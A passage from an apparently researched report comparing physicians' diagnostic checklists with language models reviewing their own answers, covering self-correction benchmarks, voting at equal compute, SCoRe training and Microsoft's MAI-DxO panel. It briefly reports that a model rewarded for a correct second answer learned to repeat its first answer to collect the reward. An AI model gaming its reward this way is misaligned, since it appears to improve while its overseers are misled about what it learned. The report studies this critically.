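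| | With checklist | With instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected per tracing | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Time spent checking (seconds) | 32 | 21 |
| Times the eye came to rest | 88 | 52 |
| Share of the 12 recordings looked at | 65% | 55% |

Each electrocardiogram combines recordings from 12 positions. With the checklist, residents looked at more of these recordings and made more small eye movements within each one, which suggests that they were examining details such as how one wave related to the next. Without it, they looked more briefly and made almost no corrections.

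The initial interpretations contained about 1.5 errors each, so the checklist removed roughly 18% of the errors. (Al-Khafaji and colleagues give the figure as 27%, apparently because they read a reduction of 0.27 errors per tracing as a percentage.) The residents also spent about 50% longer on the review when they had a checklist. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time could explain the whole benefit, and that finding out would require a trial with equal time limits.

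### The average effect, and two readings of it

The pooled analysis by Staal and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, covers 29 controlled experiments on checklists and other aids to reasoning, with 2,732 participants. The results varied too much for one average to describe them well, and about 70% of the variation between studies reflected something other than chance. Three of the studies had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. Excluding them reduced that share to 38%, and the remaining 26 studies gave an effect size of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

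By the conversions used for reflection in the previous section, the average person using a tool did better than about 58% of those without one, or three to five more correct diagnoses per hundred. Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important and say hospitals and clinics could use such tools routinely. They also recommend larger studies and tests in practice.

In a 2020 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), two of the same researchers, Laura Zwaan and Justine Staal, had judged diagnostic checklists much less favourably, writing that they "are not ready for use in clinical practice". Benefits appeared mainly among junior clinicians or on difficult cases, and few studies had looked for harms such as extra tests. Zwaan and Staal also expected experiments to exaggerate the benefit, because participants had to use the checklist every time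 and saw an unusually high proportion of hard cases.

Shimizu and colleagues (2013) gave medical students either a list of possible diagnoses or a debiasing checklist. According to AHRQ, the list of diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases and the debiasing checklist did not. On easy cases, students did worse with a checklist than when they relied on intuition. This fits the break-even condition from the first section, so a clinic with mostly easy cases could lose accuracy by using a checklist that did well in a trial.

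Reported benefits also vary with the type of study. Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 14 studies that measured a checklist's effect on diagnosis, and half reported an improvement. Four of the five studies that compared people's performance before and after using a checklist reported one, but only two of the six randomised trials did. In before-and-after studies, people can improve because they get a second attempt rather than because of the checklist, as may have happened in Rotterdam.

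There is little evidence from real clinics. Ely and Graber tested lists of possible diagnoses with primary care physicians in 2015, and AHRQ reports no significant difference from usual care. In a study of past records included in Al-Khafaji and colleagues' review, a checklist for abdominal pain was associated with an increase in accuracy from 82% to about 95% in one group of patients. But the study did not assign the checklist at random, so other differences between the patients or physicians may explain the gap. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) reports that studies of how clinicians think still take place mainly in experiments or simulations.

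The pooled result suggests that these tools probably help a little in experiments. It does not justify routine use, because the benefit is so small that a different mix of cases or inconsistent use could cancel it. The more cautious conclusion from 2020 still fits the evidence better.

### Do checklists help by supplying information?

Zwaan and Staal explain the poor results by comparing diagnostic checklists with checklists that work elsewhere in medicine. The first step on a checklist for preventing infections is to wash hands with soap. Staff already know how and why to do this, so a reminder is enough. But a physician who has settled on the wrong disease has usually not forgotten a step. As AHRQ puts it, clinicians who are asked "What else can it be?" have to evaluate their work "without any suggestion of what they might have missed."

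An earlier experiment with the heart simulator supports this. Sibbald and Cavalcanti (2011) gave some residents a patient history that pointed to one diagnosis and physical findings that pointed to another. Most of these residents rejected their first idea but still failed to find the right diagnosis. A debiasing prompt would have encouraged them to doubt the misleading history, which they had already done without a checklist. A list of heart conditions might have helped them find the right diagnosis.

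Kämmer and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that checklists help by providing information. Accuracy was 32 points higher when the checklist included the correct diagnosis than when it did not, although students received the same instructions and considered about the same number of diagnoses with either version. Students with a checklist also ordered no more tests than students without one, so the gain did not come from collecting more evidence. A list of diagnoses is a weak form of what this report's first section calls external feedback, because it contains another person's knowledge but nothing about the particular patient.

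The heart examination checklist fits this explanation less well. It named parts of an examination that the residents already knew how to perform, and it helped only when they could return to the simulator. If the information on the checklist had been enough, the residents working from memory should have improved too. The electrocardiogram checklist is similar, since cardiology residents already know that rhythm matters. When these checklists do work, they seem to do so by directing attention to evidence that is still available.

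Other results weaken the case for content checklists in general. In the 2019 electrocardiogram experiment, the content checklist did no better than the debiasing checklist or a simple instruction to be careful. Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups of studies, although the subgroups may have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. Al-Khafaji and colleagues found improvements in five of seven studies of checklists that specified tasks, and in four of ten studies of checklists aimed at thinking. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of information, because the second category includes lists of possible diagnoses as well as debiasing prompts, and some studies fall into both categories.

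How much a list helps also depends on what its user already knows. Some studies have found larger benefits for novices than for experts, and a student who has never considered a clot in the lung gains more from seeing it on a list than a physician who considers it every week. This may be one reason Ely and Graber's lists made no measurable difference to practising physicians.

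## Does a language model become more accurate when it reviews its own answer?

A language model's accuracy sometimes rises and sometimes falls when it reviews its own answer with only the question, the answer and an instruction to look for mistakes. Models usually review their answers this way, whereas the checklists that helped physicians either supplied information or directed them to evidence they could still examine. The gains are largest when the model can test its answer against explicit rules, or when its developers have trained it to self-correct. Small models without such training have done better when researchers used the same amount of computing for several fresh attempts at the question instead of self-review.

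### The early gains and what produced them

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, and used the feedback to rewrite the answer, for up to four cycles. The prompts included examples of feedback that named a specific fault and a specific remedy. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

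Most of the improvement came in writing and coding. When GPT-4 revised its replies in a conversation, the new versions won about 75% of comparisons with the originals. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On grade-school mathematics, though, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" for 94% of problems, although about 25% of its answers were wrong, so at least three-quarters of the wrong answers must have passed the review.

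Huang and colleagues then identified three weaknesses in this line of research. One was the use of the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising (see the first section). The key made the most difference on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5's initial accuracy was 75.8%. Its accuracy rose to 89.7% with the key and fell to 38.1% after one round of review without it. A model that retries only when it is wrong can rule out the wrong options one by one. Without the key, GPT-3.5 often changed a right answer to a wrong one that also seemed relevant to the question.

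Another weakness was that some first prompts left out part of the task. In one Self-Refine test, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but in the feedback step the model had to identify any that were missing. ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%, which Madaan and colleagues attributed to the refinement. Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt. ChatGPT then covered 82% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75%.

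The last weakness concerned the extra calls to the model that a critique and a revision require. The simplest alternative use of those calls is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model generates each answer, and take the most common result. This method, called self-consistency or majority voting, works because correct solutions reach the same answer while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. Huang and colleagues argued that beating a single answer proves little, so researchers should compare self-correction with voting that uses the same number of calls.

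One test used debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, rather than self-critique. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with a single answer, 83.0% with debate using nine responses per problem, and 88.2% when the most common of nine responses was taken as its answer.

### Self-critique against voting at the same cost

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, applied the rule to self-critique. The experiment used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered 150 grade-school and 150 competition problems. Mirzaei counted every token (a word or piece of a word) that a method generated, including its critiques, then ran voting with the same number of tokens for fresh attempts. The table gives the percentage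 of correct answers.

| Model and problems | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion, grade-school** | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| **1.5 billion, competition** | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| **3 billion, grade-school** | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| **3 billion, competition** | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| **7 billion, grade-school** | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| **7 billion, competition** | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

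In five of the six rows, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single answer, though it generated five or six times as many tokens. The reviews either left nearly every answer unchanged or introduced as many errors as they corrected. With the same number of tokens, voting raised accuracy by two to six points.

Mirzaei also tested other methods, including debate and planning before solving, making 36 comparisons in all. No method clearly beat voting, and voting was clearly better in ten comparisons. With 150 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about five or six points, so it may have missed small advantages for some methods.

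One of these tests separates the effect of judging from the effect of the amount of computation. Mirzaei had the model write eight solutions and pick the one it rated best, then compared that pick with the most common answer among the same eight, a method called voting. For the two smaller models, voting was more accurate by 5 to 17 points. For the largest, the gap was two points or less, which could be chance. Larger models may therefore lose less accuracy by judging their own work. But rewriting did not improve in the same way, since Self-Refine still scored six points below voting on competition problems with the largest model.

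In a related method, Reflexion, the model tries again only if it judges its first answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never tried again, even though more than half of its answers to the competition problems were wrong.

All three models are small by current standards, and Mirzaei used one fixed version of each method, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. Eight essays would all be different, so voting is hard to apply to the writing tasks where Self-Refine did best.

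### Results for 29 open models

Zhang tested whether a model's revised answer is better than its first, using 29 free-to-download models with up to 123 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about a passage of text, grade-school arithmetic problems, and yes/no questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

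Accuracy in reading comprehension changed by less than one percentage point for 18 of the 28 models, but it fell sharply for a few. Devstral 2, the largest, dropped from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so the model must either have switched its answers systematically or given replies that the scoring program could not read, which Zhang counted as wrong.

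Two of Zhang's cases show that the recovery rate gives little information by itself. Both involve Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, became wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, became right | 381 | 122 |
| Stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Recovery rate | 35% | 35% |
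| Harm rate | 19% | 5% |
| Accuracy before and after | 17.4%, 43.0% | 89.3%, 88.2% |

Each model corrected 35% of its wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one.

The gain of 25 points in arithmetic probably overstates what self-review can do. An accuracy of 17% is very low for grade-school problems. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters got 22% on the first pass in Zhang's experiment, but 89% on a sample of the same problems in Mirzaei's. Something in Zhang's set-up, perhaps a short limit on answer length or a strict format, seems to have lowered the first scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from models finishing or reformatting their answers on review, rather than correcting faulty reasoning.

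The wording of the request to review also affects the result. In a separate test on reading comprehension, Zhang kept the first answers of 11 models fixed and varied only the review instruction. All five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it, lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least. As encouragement to switch grew stronger, the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

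Huang and colleagues had found a similar effect with an older model, Llama 2, whose initial accuracy on mathematics was 62.0%. When they asked it to verify its answer and explain, accuracy fell to 58.0%. When they told it that the answer could be right or wrong and asked it to report any serious problems, accuracy fell to 43.5%. A request to find problems may act as a hint that there are some, and a model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones has little basis for rejecting the hint.

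### Tasks where the model can check its answer

Stav and colleagues obtained much better results by choosing tasks where review could plausibly help. They tested five models on logical satisfiability, the task, described in the first section, of finding values that make a formula true. Finding the values can take a long search, but the review prompt only asked the model to go through the formula's clauses one at a time.

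The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark written by experts. The recovery and harm rates were calculated from published figures, which are given as shares of all questions.

| Model | Satisfiability: accuracy | Recovery | Harm | Expert questions: accuracy | Recovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Large** | 34.6% to 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% to 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
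| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 75.6% to 93.6% | 73% | 0% | 11.0% to 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 78.6% to 92.7% | 68% | under 1% | 13.5% to 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 60.7% to 82.9% | 58% | under 1% | 16.5% to 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| **Gemini Pro** | 97.0% to 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% to 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview for satisfiability and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.

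On the satisfiability problems, the models corrected at least half of their errors and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. On the expert questions, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers, but their accuracy still rose because they had few right answers to begin with. Claude Haiku started with 22 right answers out of 200 (11%), abandoned 17 of them and gained 22 others. A review that keeps so few right answers looks more like a new guess than a check, and a new guess may well score higher than 11% on multiple-choice questions.

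To see whether ease of checking explains such differences, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate 23 kinds of reasoning problem from the benchmark BBEH on how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the problem takes. Average gains tended to be larger for problems that rated higher on either scale, with rank correlations of 0.65 for verification and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Logic puzzles with the highest reasoning score gained 16 points, while film recommendations, which rated low on both scales, lost four.

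Reviewing an answer can also make it worse when no answer is strictly right or wrong. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku reviewed its clues, it changed them in 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often and scored better after review.

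Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, corrected all seven of its errors on satisfiability problems but improved by only 1.1 and 1.4 points on two sets of BBEH problems, where it started above 80%. It had fewer errors left to correct, and it may already do much of its checking before its first answer. The experiments by Mirzaei, Zhang, and Stav and colleagues leave out the strongest models of late 2026, and Zhang tested no commercial frontier models.

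Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with voting or other uses of the same computation, so their gains do not meet Huang and colleagues' standard. Voting would be the wrong comparison for satisfiability, because one problem can have many valid solutions. It would be fairer to generate a second answer from scratch and have a program check both. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would be right about 94% of the time for Claude Haiku and 57% for Mistral Large. Self-review reached 94% and 65%, respectively. Real second attempts would do somewhat worse, because both attempts tend to fail on hard problems. Self-review might therefore do better than a second attempt, although going through every clause may use more tokens. A program that checks the clauses would use less computation and be more reliable than either model.

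### Training models to correct themselves

In the experiments so far, researchers changed only the prompt, but Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) changed the model itself in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that scored well. The program used an answer key during training, but the model had no access to the key when the researchers tested it.

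Simpler kinds of training did not work well. Kumar and colleagues first had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash imitate examples of successful corrections. Those examples contained mistakes the model had made before this training. Afterward it made different mistakes and was worse at correcting them. The researchers then rewarded the model for a correct second answer. It learned to give its best answer on the first attempt and repeat it on the second, which earned as much reward as a real correction.

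Their solution, called SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training improves the second answer while keeping first answers close to those of the original model, so that the second answer stops being a copy of the first. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two answers, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α for a positive constant. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far during training, the second answer earns

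r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Correcting a wrong answer scores 1 + α, and keeping a right answer scores 1. Leaving a wrong answer wrong scores 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −α. This scoring encourages the model to change an answer, but only when the change is likely to improve it.

Kumar and colleagues tested the model on 500 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns convert their published figures into rates.

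| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer | Second answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Before training, reviewing its own answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers.

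SCoRe also improved accuracy when the total number of solutions was held equal. With 32 first attempts per problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When Kumar and colleagues instead had the model write 16 first attempts and correct each one, then took a vote, accuracy rose by 10.5 points.

*PAG* (2025) reports a larger advantage for a trained version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Self-correction followed by a vote beat ordinary voting with four times the budget. Mirzaei used the same model without this training, and Self-Refine lost to voting by six points on problems from the same benchmark. Training is therefore the most likely reason for the difference.

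Some evidence suggests that models can also beat voting without training aimed at self-correction. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), a method that refines one answer through several steps outperformed parallel voting at equal computation on three families of open models, GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. These models are newer than Mirzaei's, and some already had extensive training in long reasoning. The method gives more weight to answers that the model generated with greater certainty, so part of its advantage may come from this weighting rather than the refinement.

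Developers usually train reasoning models with a simpler reward than SCoRe's, one that depends on whether the final answer is correct. This makes models better at solving problems, but not necessarily at judging solutions. *FABSVer* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained this way often judged their own wrong solutions to be correct. It is one of several recent projects that train a model to solve problems and verify solutions at the same time.

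*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the answer key differently, to teach a model to critique its own solutions. A model that cannot find the flaw in its solution can often find it by comparing that solution with a correct one. The researchers therefore used the model with access to the correct solution as a teacher for the version that sees only its own attempt. Training worked when the student wrote its own feedback and learned from how the teacher would have continued it, but failed when the student copied feedback the teacher had written. The researchers attributed the failure to the student drifting into passages unlike any it had trained on when it later wrote feedback itself. Kumar and colleagues had found much the same problem when training on examples of corrections.

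### Rechecking inside reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer in their working, then recheck it before giving a final reply. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this apparent self-correction changes the answer. They collected 3,427 worked solutions from each of eight open models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from five sets of competition-style mathematics. Another language model marked every point where the working reached an answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks to be correct. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the next.

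More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the existing answer. For most models, under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the models' tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A good check should confirm a right answer, so a high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself. The rechecks also did more good than harm overall, a better result than many of the prompted reviews in Zhang's experiment. But the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find. Kang and colleagues did not test whether voting would have made better use of the tokens. Their method also misses any mistake that a model corrects before it first reaches an answer, so it probably understates how much the models correct in their working as a whole.

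*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes similar behaviour in two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The models' checks after their first answer mostly repeated their earlier reasoning. These checks corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections were to the answer's format.

Models trained on solutions full of rechecks perform better, even though the rechecks correct so little. Kang and colleagues investigated why. They cut long worked solutions short after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two smaller models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest version were about four points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and more effective rechecking for 0.3. Kang and colleagues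 suggest that a solution with several rechecks shows the model more than one route to the same answer, which helps it solve new problems at the first attempt.

Models sometimes correct an error without showing the correction in their visible working. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the working of four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In 55% to 78% of cases on grade-school problems, three of the models, all smaller relatives of DeepSeek-R1, carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, a version of Qwen3, did so in 43%.

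The models seldom corrected their own errors. When their unaltered reasoning on the same problems led to a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only 5% to 11% of the time. The planted errors were simple slips that the models would rarely make unprompted, in problems that were otherwise within their ability. A model's own errors are more likely to come from something it cannot do or has misunderstood, and reviewing the answer does not fix that. Experiments with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well models correct their own mistakes, as with the residents misled by a Wikipedia entry.

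## What happens when a model reviews its own medical answers?

Self-review has raised or lowered the accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by at most two percentage points on medical exam questions. A Microsoft system that gives a model a built-in challenger does better on hard cases than the same model alone. But the system also orders tests, and the published comparisons don't separate the challenger's effect from that of the rest of the system.

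### Up to ten reviews of one answer

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested the two OpenAI models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA comes from US licensing exams, HeadQA comes from Spanish specialist exams, and PubMedQA contains questions about the findings in research abstracts. The researchers first prompted the model to act as a board-certified physician, reason step by step and give an answer. They then gave it the question, its answer and its reasoning, and prompted it to act as a critical reviewer. If the model found no error, the review ended. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer and reviewed those, for up to ten rounds.

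| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MedQA** | 1,273 | 87.8%, 88.8% | 74.8%, 76.0% |
| **HeadQA** | 244 | 91.4%, 90.6% | 79.1%, 79.1% |
| **PubMedQA** | 500 | 70.8%, 69.0% | 71.6%, 69.6% |

After reviewing its own answers, GPT-4o had about 13 more correct on MedQA, two fewer on HeadQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA. The net gain was about two correct answers out of 2,017 questions. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

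GPT-4o accepted its first answer in more than 85% of cases on every question set. On PubMedQA, it initially got 146 of the 500 questions wrong but rejected fewer than 75 answers, right or wrong, so at least 72 errors (about half) passed the first review. Further rounds of review didn't reliably improve accuracy. It usually settled after a few rounds, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA went up and down from one round to the next.

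Starting accuracy does not explain why MedQA scores rose and PubMedQA scores fell. GPT-4o began MedQA with about seven right answers for every wrong one, so for its score to rise, the share of wrong answers it corrected must have been more than seven times the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones. On PubMedQA a ratio of about 2.4 would have been enough, but the model's ratio was lower. If the changes are real, the model was much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on PubMedQA than on MedQA. Zhan and colleagues suggest that MedQA's licensing questions often take several steps, so reviewing them can expose a faulty assumption. An error on PubMedQA may instead come from misreading the abstract, and rereading one's own reasoning does little to correct a misreading.

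OpenAI released both models in 2024, and neither is a reasoning model, so the results may not carry over to current ones. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that recent models were highly accurate at final diagnosis but poorer at listing the diagnoses that might explain a case, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). They didn't test self-review, but this weakness may make it harder for newer models to review their answers by considering alternatives.

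### Questions with a bias planted in them

Researchers can also try to mislead a model, as Mamede's group misled residents. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) introduced BiasMedQA, a benchmark of 1,273 US medical licensing exam questions altered to imitate biases common in clinical practice. GPT-4 resisted the biases well. Two open models, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and the medical model PMC Llama with 13 billion, lost far more accuracy. Medical training evidently did not protect PMC Llama, although it was also the smaller of the two.

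The residents had to overcome a memory, but here the misleading material is in the text of the exam questions, so a model can avoid the bias by treating a sentence as irrelevant. Doing well on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model would avoid a bias it had picked up in training.

A debiasing prompt tells the model about such biases and asks it to guard against them. It can do little to help a model like GPT-4, which the planted material rarely misleads. It could also cause errors on ordinary questions, where a detail that looks like a distraction may be the clue to the diagnosis. A test of the prompt should therefore compare answers with and without it on both the altered and the original questions. If only the altered questions were tested, a model could improve just by ignoring more of what it reads about the patient.

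### One model as a panel of five doctors

Microsoft has built a form of debiasing prompt into a working system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how it makes a single language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates it after each finding.
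- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and for signs that the panel has fixed on its first idea, then proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and against expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

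The challenger's job resembles the step in deliberate reflection where a physician lists the findings against a diagnosis. Dr. Checklist is less like the checklists physicians have tried, because it doesn't warn about biases or list diseases to consider.

Nori and colleagues tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, the panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Another language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel orders a test that isn't in the original case, that model makes up a plausible result.

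In one case, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling, with thickened tissue around her kidneys and major arteries. The panel first favoured IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger said that bone involvement would suggest Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare build-up of certain immune cells in the tissues, but agreed that a blood test for IgG4 should come first. When the result was normal, the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones.

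MAI-DxO's panel changed its diagnosis after a test result. The physicians in the Bern experiment, *Think Twice*, never received external feedback of this kind. MAI-DxO's scores reflect the benefits of both challenging a diagnosis and choosing good tests, and challenging the diagnosis may account for a small part of the total.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 diagnosed 83.2% of the hard cases correctly. General physicians working alone got 36.1% right with reference materials and 22.3% without. On 325 cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

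GPT-5 on its own, with a short plain prompt, scored 78.9% on the hard cases, which accounts for about 43 of the 47 points separating MAI-DxO from the physicians with references. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Sizov, 2026) also gives results for other models.

| Model and cases | Model alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, hard cases | 78.9% | 83.2% |
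| GPT-5.5, hard cases | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard cases | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5, emergency cases | about the same | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

Microsoft's researchers told reporters that gains shrink as models approach the maximum score. That may explain GPT-5.5's results on the emergency cases, but it is less convincing for GPT-5, which started at around 80% on both sets and improved on only one. The hard cases may instead offer more chances to find a rare disease with a well-chosen test.

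### Does the challenger deserve the credit?

Nori and colleagues report no comparison in which only the challenger, or any other single role, is removed from the panel. Their variants limit the budget, forbid tests or run several panels at once. The comparisons that Antipov and Sizov report from *Science* also compare the model alone with the full panel.

The case for the challenger rests on Nori and colleagues' own reading of cases where the panel and OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, disagreed. They found that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 alone tended to stick with its first diagnosis. Their main example is a patient who drank hand sanitiser in hospital while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis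 wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison in the first round, so the panel started with a better idea than o3 did, and the challenger had no mistaken diagnosis to overturn.

Other parts of the system could also explain the gains. The plain prompt told the model little more than to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, so the panel's detailed instructions may have helped in ways unrelated to self-checking. GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5 with the plain prompt but higher with the panel, which suggests that the plain prompt left some of the newer model's ability unused.

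Repeated attempts helped about as much as the roles did. In the 2025 experiments, o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the panel. That gain of about ten cases could be due to chance, though the panel also cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Running several panels independently and having another panel choose among their diagnoses raised accuracy to 85.5%. For o3, only this larger gain over working alone was statistically significant. For weaker models, the single panel's gains were significant, so the roles as a group probably help those models.

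### Can physician trials and model benchmarks be compared?

The experiments all involve reading a written case, answering and then reviewing the answer, but they differ in ways that affect the size of any gain from the review.

| | Physician trials | Model benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | Usually a diagnosis in the physician's own words | Often a choice from a few options |
| **Scoring** | Often gives partial credit | Usually right or wrong |
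| **Difficulty** | Often cases that physicians are known to get wrong | From exams that models nearly master to very hard cases |
| **Memory of the first answer** | Stays with the physician | Researchers can remove it |
| **Fresh attempts at a case** | One | As many as researchers want |
| **Fatigue** | Can build up over a session | None if each question starts a new conversation |
| **Cost of a second look** | From seconds to several minutes of a physician's time | Usually a small amount of computing |

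Multiple-choice questions remove one of the most common causes of diagnostic error, failing to consider the correct diagnosis, because the correct answer is always among the options. In the Swiss ward records, clinicians who made an error had usually not considered the correct diagnosis. The options are like the complete version of the checklist that Kämmer and colleagues gave students. They also make it easier to correct an error by luck. A model that switches from a wrong answer to a random one of the other three options will be right a third of the time, whereas a physician who switches to a random disease will almost never be right.

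The graders in Bern gave partial credit, which also changes the count. In the Microsoft experiment, Nori and colleagues had a language model grade each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted only 4 or 5 as correct, so a diagnosis with the right kind of disease but a seriously wrong cause got no credit. Revising a vague diagnosis to a nearly right one could raise a physician's score in Bern but leave a score in the Microsoft experiment unchanged.

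The break-even condition implies that the same rates of correction and error can raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones. Suppose a reviewer corrects 10% of wrong answers and changes 2% of right answers to wrong ones. Review would raise accuracy by about seven percentage points from a starting point of 22%, roughly where the Bern physicians began, but lower it by about half a point from GPT-4o's 87.8% on MedQA. The four-point rise in Bern and the one-point rise on MedQA therefore do not show that physicians are better than GPT-4o at finding their own mistakes, and GPT-4o may well have been the more selective reviewer.

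Converting the gains into effect sizes makes the comparison worse, because the spread of scores means something different in each field. The spread between the physicians in Bern was about 16 percentage points, so a one-point gain would be an effect size of 0.06. A benchmark usually tests one model, so the only comparable spread is between repeated runs. If that spread were half a point, the same gain would be an effect size of 2.0. Sample sizes aren't comparable either, because a thousand questions can measure precisely how GPT-4o performs on that exam but still sample only one model, while the 167 physicians in Bern give some idea of how physicians vary.

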